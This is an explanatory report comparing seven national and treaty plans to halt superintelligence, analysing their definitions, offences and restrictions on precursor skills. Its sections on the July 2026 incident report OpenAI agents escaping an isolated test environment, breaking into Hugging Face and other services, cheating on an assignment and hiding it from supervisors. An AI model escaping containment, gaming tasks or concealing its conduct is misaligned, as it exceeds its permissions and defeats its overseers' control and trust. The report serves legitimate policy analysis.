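# National first-phase measures in plans to halt superintelligence

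## The plans and what each asks of a country before a treaty

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, but several AI companies are working towards it. A growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop them, because nobody has shown how people could keep control of such a system. Seven of their documents, dating from October 2024 to September 2026, set out how a government might do this. They are an essay, a policy plan, a short brief for lawmakers, a campaign group's proposal, a draft treaty and two bills, one in the British Parliament and one in the US Congress.

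A ban in one country leaves developers everywhere else free to carry on, so most of these documents propose an eventual international agreement. Agreements take years, but a country can do a good deal in the meantime. A plan's first phase is the set of measures a country would take under it before any international agreement binds that country. "First phase" is this report's label for comparing the documents, some of which have no explicit stages.

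### Training compute and FLOP

Much of this regulation is based on how much computation goes into an AI system. A modern AI model starts as a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. To train it, developers use software that runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired result, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this over a vast body of data. All of this is done with multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP in a training run is the model's training compute. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Two of the plans use a cut-off of 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

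FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a whole data centre. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as kilometres relate to kilometres per hour. A data centre that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. A government can therefore limit the FLOP used in a training run, the FLOP/s of the data centre where it happens, or both. A compute threshold is the amount of FLOP or FLOP/s above which a duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies.

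Regulating compute appeals to people who want enforceable rules because compute depends on physical objects. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) argues that the supply chain for AI chips is so centralised that governments could oversee it worldwide. The same proposal also gives the main reason for caution, which is that hardware and training methods keep improving, so the cost of training a model of a given size keeps falling. A fixed threshold will therefore let through more and more capable systems.

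### Why act before a treaty

The simplest reason for a country to act before a treaty is that treaties take time to negotiate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The annotations describe earlier arms control agreements, including the START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. A legislature can pass a statute much faster if a majority supports it.

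There is also a diplomatic reason for a domestic ban. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, describes such a ban as a first step towards an international agreement. A government that has already passed a ban presumably has a better case when it asks others to do the same.

Neither reason shows how long a country can keep its measures in place alone. PauseAI thinks not very long, because no country or company will keep giving up a competitive advantage while others continue. ControlAI's 2024 plan makes a much bolder claim for national measures.

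### ControlAI: a plan, a brief and a bill

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, began with a treaty. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), he and a co-author drafted a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power. They said few people had tried to make such a proposal concrete. The draft is now of interest mainly as a precursor to later plans.

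ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. It is a policy plan, without the force or the wording of a statute. The plan assumes that AI could drive humanity extinct, and then asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. The answer comes in three phases:

- Phase 0, "Safety", consists of institutions, laws and policies that countries should adopt immediately. ControlAI claims that, with correct execution, they should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.
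- Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the controls.
- Phase 2, "Flourishing", turns to research: a science of measuring intelligence, and ways of engineering AI that stays under human control.

Starship006 (2024), a pseudonymous critic of the plan, summarizes the four conditions of Phase 0: no AI improves other AIs, no AI can break out of its environment, no AI is "unbounded", and general intelligence stays below the superhuman level. "Unbounded" means roughly that nobody can show in advance what the system will and will not do.

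Phase 0 goes beyond national law, because it relies on an international treaty for part of its enforcement, alongside independent national agencies and oversight inside companies. Phase 1 then supplies the mechanisms that keep such an agreement from falling apart. The 20-year claim is about stopping "anyone", which no single country's law can do. It can hold only if every country able to host a very large training run adopts Phase 0 at about the same time, and by then those countries would already have something close to a treaty. A country that adopts the national rules alone can only stop the work inside its own borders and set an example.

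ControlAI then condensed *A Narrow Path* for legislators. Its programme for approaching lawmakers, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, connects that plan to briefs on policies a country can adopt at once. The country-neutral brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, is a few pages long in a copy from May 2025. The United Kingdom, the United States and other countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that study advanced models, and ControlAI mainly wants each country to turn its institute into an independent regulator. The regulator would license developers, data centres and applications, and enforce a list of forbidden capabilities. The four entries on the list are the four conditions of *A Narrow Path* in slightly different words.

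The regulator brief has no phases and does not call for a treaty. It proposes to give legal force to promises that governments and companies made at the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. All its measures are national, so it is the clearest example of a first phase among the seven documents. Britain had not followed the advice by December 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) still described the job of the country's AI Security Institute as building evidence about risks so that the government is equipped to understand them. This is a research role, which falls well short of the power to refuse a licence.

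ControlAI drafted a UK bill to put the campaign into law, with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The opening section of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in its May 2026 draft, lists three purposes: to prevent the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to secure demonstrable progress towards an international agreement. Precursors are resources (including computing power), capabilities and lines of research that lead towards superintelligence. Unlike the brief, the draft does not provide for licences or a new regulator. It gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who may delegate enforcement to a public authority.

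Under the bill, a person commits an offence only by carrying out banned activities in the United Kingdom or by directing such UK activities from abroad. PauseAI observed in 2024 that the United States is home to virtually all the leading AI companies, and if that is even roughly right, a British ban would do little directly to the race it is meant to end. The bill's effect on that race would therefore depend largely on its duty to negotiate. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, convene or co-convene ministerial meetings twice a year, and report to Parliament on progress every year.

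Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it is a private member's bill, one introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills very rarely become law. They need parliamentary time and usually government support. The definition of superintelligence that Out-Law quotes from the bill matches the May draft almost word for word, so the draft is probably a good guide to the version before Parliament, though details may differ.

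*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of the presentation that the government would not back the bill because a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures aimed at risks to national security. Ministers may still think the danger is real. Nine months earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that there was much debate and uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". A new government has taken office since then, so his answer is only weak evidence of what the present one believes.

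Sobel argues for haste and wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He counts more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a security threat and support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. That is real sympathy for regulation, but it doesn't amount to votes for this bill, whose terms go well beyond that call.

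### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team works in the opposite direction, from the treaty back to the present. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the team published in November 2025, centres on the full text of a draft agreement, with commentary. This draft is separate from the one that accompanies the book. States that adopted the agreement would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The team reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and asks what governments should do even if the risk is no higher.

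This is the text of a treaty, so its articles bind no state until it joins. The steps MIRI wants countries to take before then are in two appendices. Appendix B lists immediate steps that different actors could take towards the agreement, and Appendix C describes a staged route from the current world to the full regime. A further appendix covers finding existing AI chips and bringing them under monitoring, which any country would have to do before it could comply with the treaty.

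The comparison is limited because the UK bill creates offences and penalties, while MIRI's appendices advise governments on how to prepare. A government could follow only part of that advice without breaking any rule. If a restriction appears in the articles of the agreement but not in Appendix B or C, MIRI wants it applied worldwide but is not necessarily asking one country to adopt it first.

### Aguirre's essay and PauseAI's proposal

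Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay dated 5 March 2025, Aguirre (2025) wants to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. His limit therefore applies earlier in AI development than a ban on superintelligence alone would. He describes companies competing to build more capable AI and spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, and he devotes part of the essay to what they should build instead.

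The essay is addressed to the public and policymakers and is not written as a legal text. For a country acting before a treaty, the most important part is an appendix on how a government could begin to enforce limits on computing power. The appendix is unusually practical for an essay, but a legislature would still have to write the law.

PauseAI asks for the most abrupt stop and explains the least about how one country should carry it out. In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI calls for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group writes that individual countries "can and should" do this right now, and it singles out the United States, or even California alone.

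After that, the proposal moves almost immediately to the global level. PauseAI calls for a summit, a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would approve large training runs and the release of models. The licensing and verification it describes belong to this international system. The proposal also includes two domestic measures that would slow development: a ban on training with copyrighted material and legal liability for the makers of models that criminals use. It does not specify which national body should order the pause, or with what powers.

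Its cut-off is also out of date. Companies have trained many systems beyond GPT-4 since 2023, so a government that adopted the 2024 wording today would cap new training below the level of existing systems. PauseAI appears to have since reworded the page and may also have changed its position.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The newest plan is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. When they announced it on 3 September 2026, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. They introduced the bill on 23 September, and their press release,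 which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, offers the bill text and a section-by-section summary. The sponsors changed their short description of superintelligence between the two dates, so accounts from early September may not match the bill.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, according to Sanders and Casar's one-page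 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary does not make the ban or the pause wait for a treaty, and the pause can end regardless of what other countries have done.

To justify the bill, Sanders's office cited recent events, chiefly a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to evade their restrictions. It also noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a researcher on safety systems at OpenAI.

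In one way this is the most consequential of the seven documents, because it would apply in the country where most of the leading developers work and so could change the course of AI development even if no other state joined in. It is also very unlikely to pass soon, and the Los Angeles Times gives it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He was not necessarily using the word as the bill does. In the same speech he ordered the government to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know the word's technical meaning. But he also said that he would not rein AI in. The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a priority if they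 win back both chambers in the November midterm elections.

The table lists the seven documents by date, with their status in early October 2026.

| Plan | Form | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Policy plan in three phases | October 2024 | Published; ControlAI's later briefs build on it |
| PauseAI's proposal | Campaign proposal | Version of 9 October 2024 | Published; apparently reworded since |
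| Aguirre's plan | Essay with appendices | 5 March 2025 | Published; no legal text |
| ControlAI's regulator brief | Brief for lawmakers | Copy of May 2025 | Published; no legal text |
| MIRI agreement | Draft treaty with appendices | November 2025 | Published proposal |
| ControlAI's UK bill | Private member's bill | Draft of May 2026; presented 8 September 2026 | Presented; the UK government will not back it |
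| Sanders and Casar's bill | Bill in the US Congress | Announced 3 September 2026; introduced 23 September 2026 | Introduced, with full text out; long odds |

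## How each plan defines the superintelligence it bans

A court or regulator enforcing one of these plans would have to decide whether a particular system was a superintelligence, and there is no agreed test for this. Some plans base their bans on the damage a system could do and others on how it compares with people, while Aguirre uses the properties of the system itself.

The table summarizes each definition. The entry for Sanders and Casar follows the version they introduced in late September 2026. Aguirre's definition comes from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. MIRI's comes from the draft treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares published with their book.

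| Plan | What it would ban | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| UK bill | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Capacity for harm |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Superiority to people, or capacity for harm |
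| Regulator brief and *A Narrow Path* | AI that surpasses human intelligence in general | Superiority to people |
| Aguirre's plan | AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once | Properties of the system |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Superintelligence, and activities that materially advance toward it | That an activity leads toward superintelligence |
| PauseAI's proposal | Training AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Superiority to a named model |

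PauseAI's cut-off is the odd one out, since it makes no attempt to define superintelligence.

### Damage to national security

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill defines an AI system broadly, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Any modern language model meets this definition, because training, not a programmer, sets its parameters. Arguments in court would mainly be about section 3, under which an AI system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage national security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police).

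A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the system could defeat or evade these authorities and, by doing so, seriously damage national security. Some of the definition's verbs are much easier to satisfy than others, since ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day, while neutralising the army would be an extraordinary feat. In practice, the requirement of serious damage to national security would be the main limit keeping less capable systems outside the definition.

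The definition depends on whether a system could defeat or evade the authorities, and doesn't mention intelligence. A narrow hacking system that could blind the intelligence services would count even if it could do nothing else. A system that outperformed every scientist in the world would count only if it could also defeat or evade the authorities, although a system that good probably could. Out-Law reported that when Sobel presented the bill, he described superintelligence as able to improve itself, replicate itself and resist being shut down. Section 3 includes none of these features, so a prosecutor would not have to prove them.

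The word "can" means that no damage needs to have happened. It also makes the case hard to prove, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the intelligence services by letting it try. Both sides would probably rely on simulations and expert witnesses instead. Some of the best evidence would concern weaknesses in the police and the army, which ministers would not want discussed in open court.

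ControlAI has also defined superintelligence more narrowly. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal, made with Sobel, to add emergency shutdown powers to a separate cyber security bill. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three. The later bill requires neither autonomy nor any effect on international stability, so it might also cover a system that is dangerous only when a hostile person directs it.

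### Comparison with people

Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, from 3 September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The 23 September press release, which Orlando Advocate reprints, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports nearly the same test from the bill text, with "domains or tasks" instead of "domains".

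Both changes narrow the ban. It no longer covers a system that only equals people, or one that beats them at many things but not most of them. This makes the bill easier to defend against the charge of banning existing products, but the ban also applies later.

The phrase about easy modification is missing from the later press release and from news reports of the bill, though it may still be in the full text. The phrase matters because a developer can make a powerful model look weaker than it is. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Keep The Future Human points out that people can probably remove such safeguards once a model is open to general use and modification. Without the phrase, a developer could argue that a court should judge the model only with its safeguards in place.

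Even under the narrower wording, a court would have to decide which humans to use for comparison, since an average adult and a leading specialist set very different standards. It would also have to decide how to count domains. A system that is superb at mathematics excels in one domain if mathematics counts as a single domain, but in three if algebra, geometry and statistics are counted separately. Expert witnesses could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results by dividing up human thought differently.

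The bill's second, independent test covers AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Like the British test, it is based on harm, but its threshold is much higher. The summary of 3 September gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. The later press release sensibly dropped "undermining", which a court could have interpreted broadly enough to cover a disinformation campaign.

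The US ban covers more kinds of conduct than the British one. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would forbid acquiring and distributing a superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals unconnected with a company, would be criminally liable if they broke the law recklessly. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* also reports that recklessness is enough for some offences under the House version, H.R. 10538, which Casar formally introduced a day after the Senate bill.

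ControlAI's regulator brief has the shortest definition: AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". It gives no criteria. This vagueness matters less than it would in a criminal statute, because a regulator would specify what the words mean before courts applied them. The brief proposes an AI Safety Board to define the thresholds and capabilities that trigger licensing, and the board would presumably have to define this limit too. Developers could then look up the threshold before training a model. However, the ban would be only as strict as the board made it, and companies would lobby the board.

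### Aguirre's three properties and MIRI's steps

Aguirre wants to forbid systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and capability (which he also calls intelligence). Autonomy is how far a system acts without people directing it, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Systems with only one of the three properties worry him least. For example, an automated auction bidder is autonomous, a small language model is general, and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and would need serious management.

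Under this definition, Keep The Future Human would still allow powerful AI, including general systems that are human-level but not superhuman, and passive "oracles" that answer questions without acting on the world. It would also let developers combine several components into a general, highly capable system, as long as none of the components comes close to AGI and people can monitor how they work together.

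All three properties come in degrees, but the chapter provides no scale for autonomy and no score at which a system becomes too general, so a legislature could not copy the definition into a statute as it stands. A second requirement in the same chapter, that autonomous systems have a guarantee limiting what they can do, is more promising as law. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of something happening, plus a reason to believe the number. Engineers already calculate failure rates in other safety-critical industries. A court could at least establish whether a developer had produced such a number, although no one yet knows how to calculate a trustworthy one for a large language model.

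MIRI's approach depends less on recognising a superintelligence. In the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Article I forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to seek to do so. It also bans engaging in or permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Treaty", on the grounds that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce one. A state would comply by stopping the activities described in the other articles, without having to decide whether a given model is a superintelligence. A country could take this approach before there is a treaty, but its legislature would have to write its own list of activities.

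### The offences in the UK bill

Section 7(1) of ControlAI's draft contains two versions of the development offence, which differ in the state of mind they require. A person commits the first by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligence. The second requires only reckless disregard of the risk of doing so. Improving certain dangerous skills in an AI system and automating AI research both count as facilitating development.

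Neither version requires a finished superintelligence. A company could commit the offence halfway through a training run, or with a project that was never going to succeed.

Intention may be hard to prove, even though several companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. They mean AI that is much better than people at most things, while the bill defines it as AI that can seriously damage national security. A company's lawyers would argue that it meant to build a helpful system and took great care to prevent harm. The prosecutor would reply that "can" refers to what a system is able to do, whatever its makers hope it will do. I expect the prosecutor would win this argument, but a jury would have to follow a fairly fine distinction.

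Section 7(3) closes off three excuses in advance for anyone charged with the intentional version:

- that the activities were meant to produce benefits of any kind
- that they followed a voluntary code or a company's own safety commitments
- that they were a sideline to research for other purposes

The voluntary codes are the most important of these, because the large AI companies have all published their own safety policies. Complying with such a policy would not be a defence.

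These exclusions do not apply to a charge of recklessness, which has its own rules in section 8. The prosecutor must show a substantial risk that the activities could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. The prosecutor must also show that the defendant either failed to give the risk due consideration or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. English criminal law usually treats people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk, but under this draft, failing to consider it properly can be enough.

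The draft also makes the prosecutor's case easier to prove. If the defendant's work led to a material improvement in one of the listed dangerous skills, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk. The draft does not state whether the defendant may rebut this presumption. Breaking the government's rules on precautions can be enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

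Section 8(4) also requires the court to consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results, and whether any extra precautions were adequate. But the court must disregard precautions that were meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. Much of AI companies' safety work aims to make very capable systems controllable, and a company could not cite that work to show that it had been careful.

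Section 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligence intentionally, but not recklessly. This leaves a gap if a British firm runs a model that a foreign company built abroad and ignores strong signs that the model is a superintelligence. Section 7 may not apply, because the firm did not develop the model. Under section 9, the firm's lawyers could argue that it intended to operate an AI system but did not know that the system was a superintelligence. The draft does not make clear whether the intention must extend to that fact.

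Section 22(2) gives individuals a defence that companies do not have. They must show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might amount to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who never asked what a project was for would not meet the last condition. Government laboratories are not exempt, because the prohibitions bind the Crown.

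### The definitions applied to OpenAI's July agents

The July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet is a good case for trying out these definitions, because it happened during a test and shows how recent systems behave as well as how they score. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the agents broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services. Axios reports that they were looking for answers to complete an assignment and tried to hide their cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

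Under the UK bill, these models would probably not count as a superintelligence. They evaded the controls of OpenAI and Hugging Face, private companies that are not among the authorities in section 3. A prosecutor could argue that agents able to hide from their own developer for nearly two weeks could also hide from the police. But the prosecutor would also have to prove serious damage to national security, and stealing test answers falls far short of that.

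The developer could face a charge of recklessness over its next training run, even though the model that caused the July incident was legal. The bill's list of skills includes breaking into computers without human direction. If the company trained a successor that was materially better at this, a court would presume a substantial risk, and section 8(4) would require it to consider the July incident as a warning.

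The comparison tests give a less certain result. The incident shows considerable skill at hacking and coordination, but these are only two domains, and the US bill requires superiority in most domains. The 3 September wording would have been much easier to satisfy, because a prosecutor could have pointed to any broad range of tasks at which the models matched people. The short definitions also don't specify whether a thousand cooperating copies of a model count as one system or a thousand, which matters because a group may be able to do things that no single copy can. Nothing in the incident comes close to meeting the other test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity.

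The US bill and the regulator brief would also restrict models that fall short of superintelligence, because both ban certain dangerous capabilities. The brief's list includes escaping from a designated environment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the US bill would already outlaw leading companies' current systems, because its sponsors have described today's models as having traits on the bill's list.

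Aguirre's definition comes closest to covering the models directly. They acted without direction for days and were skilled enough to break into a well-known company. If they were also as general as leading language models usually are, they came at least close to combining his three properties. They certainly lacked any guarantee limiting what they could do. Under MIRI's Article I, whether the ban applied would depend on whether building or improving such models was one of the activities described elsewhere in the treaty. PauseAI's test is the simplest to apply because it would forbid training any model more powerful than GPT-4, whatever the model did afterwards.

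### The objection to defining a ban by its outcome

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), Katalina, a lawyer who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed bans have a basic legal flaw because they rely on definitions such as "whatever could lead to human extinction". In her view, a law that identifies what it bans only by the catastrophe it causes cannot apply until the catastrophe has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

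She also considers a reply from another writer on the forum, who asked why vague definitions should be a problem when the legal system uses them all the time. She answers that society can survive mistakes in ordinary law. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible wrong, but only to a few people. She adds that companies are very good at staying just inside a vague rule, and compares this to tax avoidance, where large firms get most of what the law was supposed to prevent without breaking it.

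Her model is nuclear arms control, which relies on measurable quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, rather than a ban on "weapons that might end humanity". For AI, she wants thresholds for capabilities that come before disaster, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. She offers these only as illustrations. She also wants strict liability, so crossing the threshold would be an offence whatever the developer intended.

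A law against things that *could* cause a disaster can apply before the disaster, just as the police can seize a bomb that nobody has set off, so the first part of the argument goes too far. The UK bill's wording, "can cause serious damage", works this way. The practical difficulty is real, though, because nobody can yet tell from a model's parameters whether it could defeat a government, whereas investigators can take a bomb apart and show how it works. Without an agreed measurement, prosecutors might hesitate until the harm had begun.

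ControlAI's draft partly avoids this by punishing preparatory work and attempts to build a superintelligence, even if no system is finished. Its penalties for people include prison, whereas Katalina expected an AI ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act, under which companies mostly face fines. Sanders and Casar also propose prison. But neither bill imposes the strict liability she wanted for building a superintelligence, because the British offence and the US penalties for individuals both require at least recklessness.

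The US bill and the regulator brief compare systems with human performance. This test does not depend on harm, so it avoids Katalina's main objection, but it is still vague. The brief's safety board could supply the sharp thresholds she wants, if it found good ones. MIRI's Article I comes closest to her position. It bans the steps themselves, for much the same reason she gives, because by the time anyone is sure that a system is a superintelligence, it may be too late. A system can have all of Aguirre's properties before it does any damage, but he also relies on limits on computing power to enforce his line, and Katalina regards these limits as a blunt substitute that companies would learn to get around.

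Reason criticizes the US bill from the opposite side, for banning systems because of what they could do rather than harm they have done. It particularly objects to a definition covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first objection would rule out any preventive law, and few people apply that standard to explosives or dangerous viruses. The second is stronger, because almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence, and a developer facing prison ought to be able to tell in advance what is forbidden.

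Precise thresholds would partly satisfy both critics, because they would apply before the harm and give developers fair notice. ControlAI's draft allows the Home Secretary to set thresholds for what counts as a material improvement in a dangerous skill. But a court may treat them only as evidence, so a developer who stayed below every published threshold could still be convicted.

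## Bans on steps that lead toward superintelligence

A developer can come very close to superintelligence without breaking a ban on it, so most of the plans also restrict some of the work that leads to it, such as teaching AI systems to hack or letting them run AI research.

One reason to ban these steps is that AI development could accelerate quickly. AI companies already use AI to help build AI. If the systems became good enough to do most of this work, each generation could help produce a better one, and nobody knows how fast that would go. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a feedback loop that could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Yearly laboratory inspections could miss the whole process. The paper also cites independent experts who, in 2025, gave median dates between 2028 and 2033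 for AI that can automate AI research.

Another reason is that certain skills would make a system hard to switch off. A model that can break into computers may be able to copy itself to machines its developer does not control, and a model that can earn money may be able to rent them. Once a model is running on such machines, a court order against the developer would do little to stop it.

The skills and methods that could lead toward superintelligence also have ordinary uses, so banning them can stop harmless work too. The plans differ widely in how much of such work they would stop.

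### The four skills in the UK bill

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill restricts precursor resources (mainly computing power), precursor skills, and lines of research that it calls accelerants. Under section 5, a skill is a precursor if getting better at it suggests a system is approaching superintelligence and the Home Secretary has specified it in regulations. The Home Secretary must specify four such skills.

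| Skill | What the system can do independently |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Gain unauthorised access to computers, networks or digital infrastructure |
| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into doing things that foreseeably cause serious harm, or that damage public safety, public health or national security |
| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough money, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, services or staff |
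| Developing high-risk technology | Design, produce, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to the public or to national security, such as biological weapons |

"Independently" means without meaningful human control over the steps. A criminal who told a model to rob a company and then did nothing more, or only supplied passwords on request, would not be exercising such control. The test is what the system could do alone, so a company could not avoid it by always keeping an expert in charge.

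Some of these definitions are very broad. The one about money has no minimum sum, so it might cover an AI agent that ran a small online shop and paid for its own server. The one about technology lists vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every ordinary car. A court could require the technology to pose a substantial risk as well, but the draft appears to treat the listed items as examples of technology that poses one.

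The definition of manipulation is narrower. A system must be about equally persuasive whatever type of action it urges, so a chatbot that was good at selling one kind of bad investment would probably not qualify. Persuading people to hold or express opinions does not count where the European Convention on Human Rights protects that expression, so an AI would not meet the definition just because it was extraordinarily good at changing people's political views.

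The Home Secretary may add skills to the list with Parliament's approval. Self-replication and resistance to shutdown are obvious candidates, since neither is on the list and Sobel mentioned both when he described superintelligence to the Commons.

### Precautions during training

Section 13 requires the Home Secretary to make regulations on how developers are to avoid material improvements in the four skills. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI, based on the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase.

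The regulations must cover three things, including training data and training rewards. Developers would have to filter their training data to reduce the material that teaches these skills. For hacking, this might mean removing working attack code. They would also have to make sure that training does not reward the skills. Companies now train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds, so a model rewarded for breaking into test computers would get better at it.

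The third requirement is much harder to meet. Developers would have to identify and manage other abilities likely to carry over into the four skills. A programmer who can find and fix a security flaw understands the code well enough to exploit it, so almost any improvement in a model's programming could also improve its hacking. Companies could comply without changing much if "manage" means testing and keeping records, but the rule could stop most progress in general-purpose models if it means holding those abilities back. The regulations would have to define the term, which may be the most important decision the bill leaves to ministers.

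Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" explaining which dangers the precautions address, how each precaution is supposed to help, why they are adequate together, and why they go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months. Frequent reviews make sense because AI changes so quickly, although they would occupy a team of officials full-time. The published reasoning would also help companies that wanted to challenge the rules in court.

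The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. The bill needs this limit because its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter that learns from its users.

### How the skills, precautions and offences fit together

If a company in London trains a model to write software and the model becomes materially better at breaking into networks, the company's legal position depends on how the model gained that ability.

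If the company did it on purpose, section 7(2) treats the work as facilitating superintelligence, which is the main offence, even if the model is nowhere near superintelligence. The bill excludes good intentions as a defence, so showing that the product was for security firms would not help. This is a serious problem for companies that build automated tools for testing their clients' defences, because a tool that can break in with a client's permission can usually do so without it. An intelligence agency that wanted its own AI hacking tools would have the same problem, because the prohibition also binds the Crown.

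If the company only wanted a better programmer and the improvement in hacking was a side effect, the prosecutor would have to rely on recklessness. The improvement would trigger the presumption of substantial risk in section 8(2). If the company had also skipped the required data filtering, section 8(3) would allow the court to infer recklessness from that breach, provided the breach happened at the time of the alleged offence and was materially connected with the risk. Together, these provisions could be enough to convict the company of the most serious offence in the bill, even though it had not planned the improvement.

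A company that took every required precaution would be safer but not completely safe, because the draft does not make compliance a defence. If tests during training showed the model's hacking scores rising and the company carried on, the prosecutor could point to the warnings it had ignored. The company would have a good argument that a reasonable developer relies on the official rules. Avoiding the tests would be worse, since failing to consider the risk can also be reckless.

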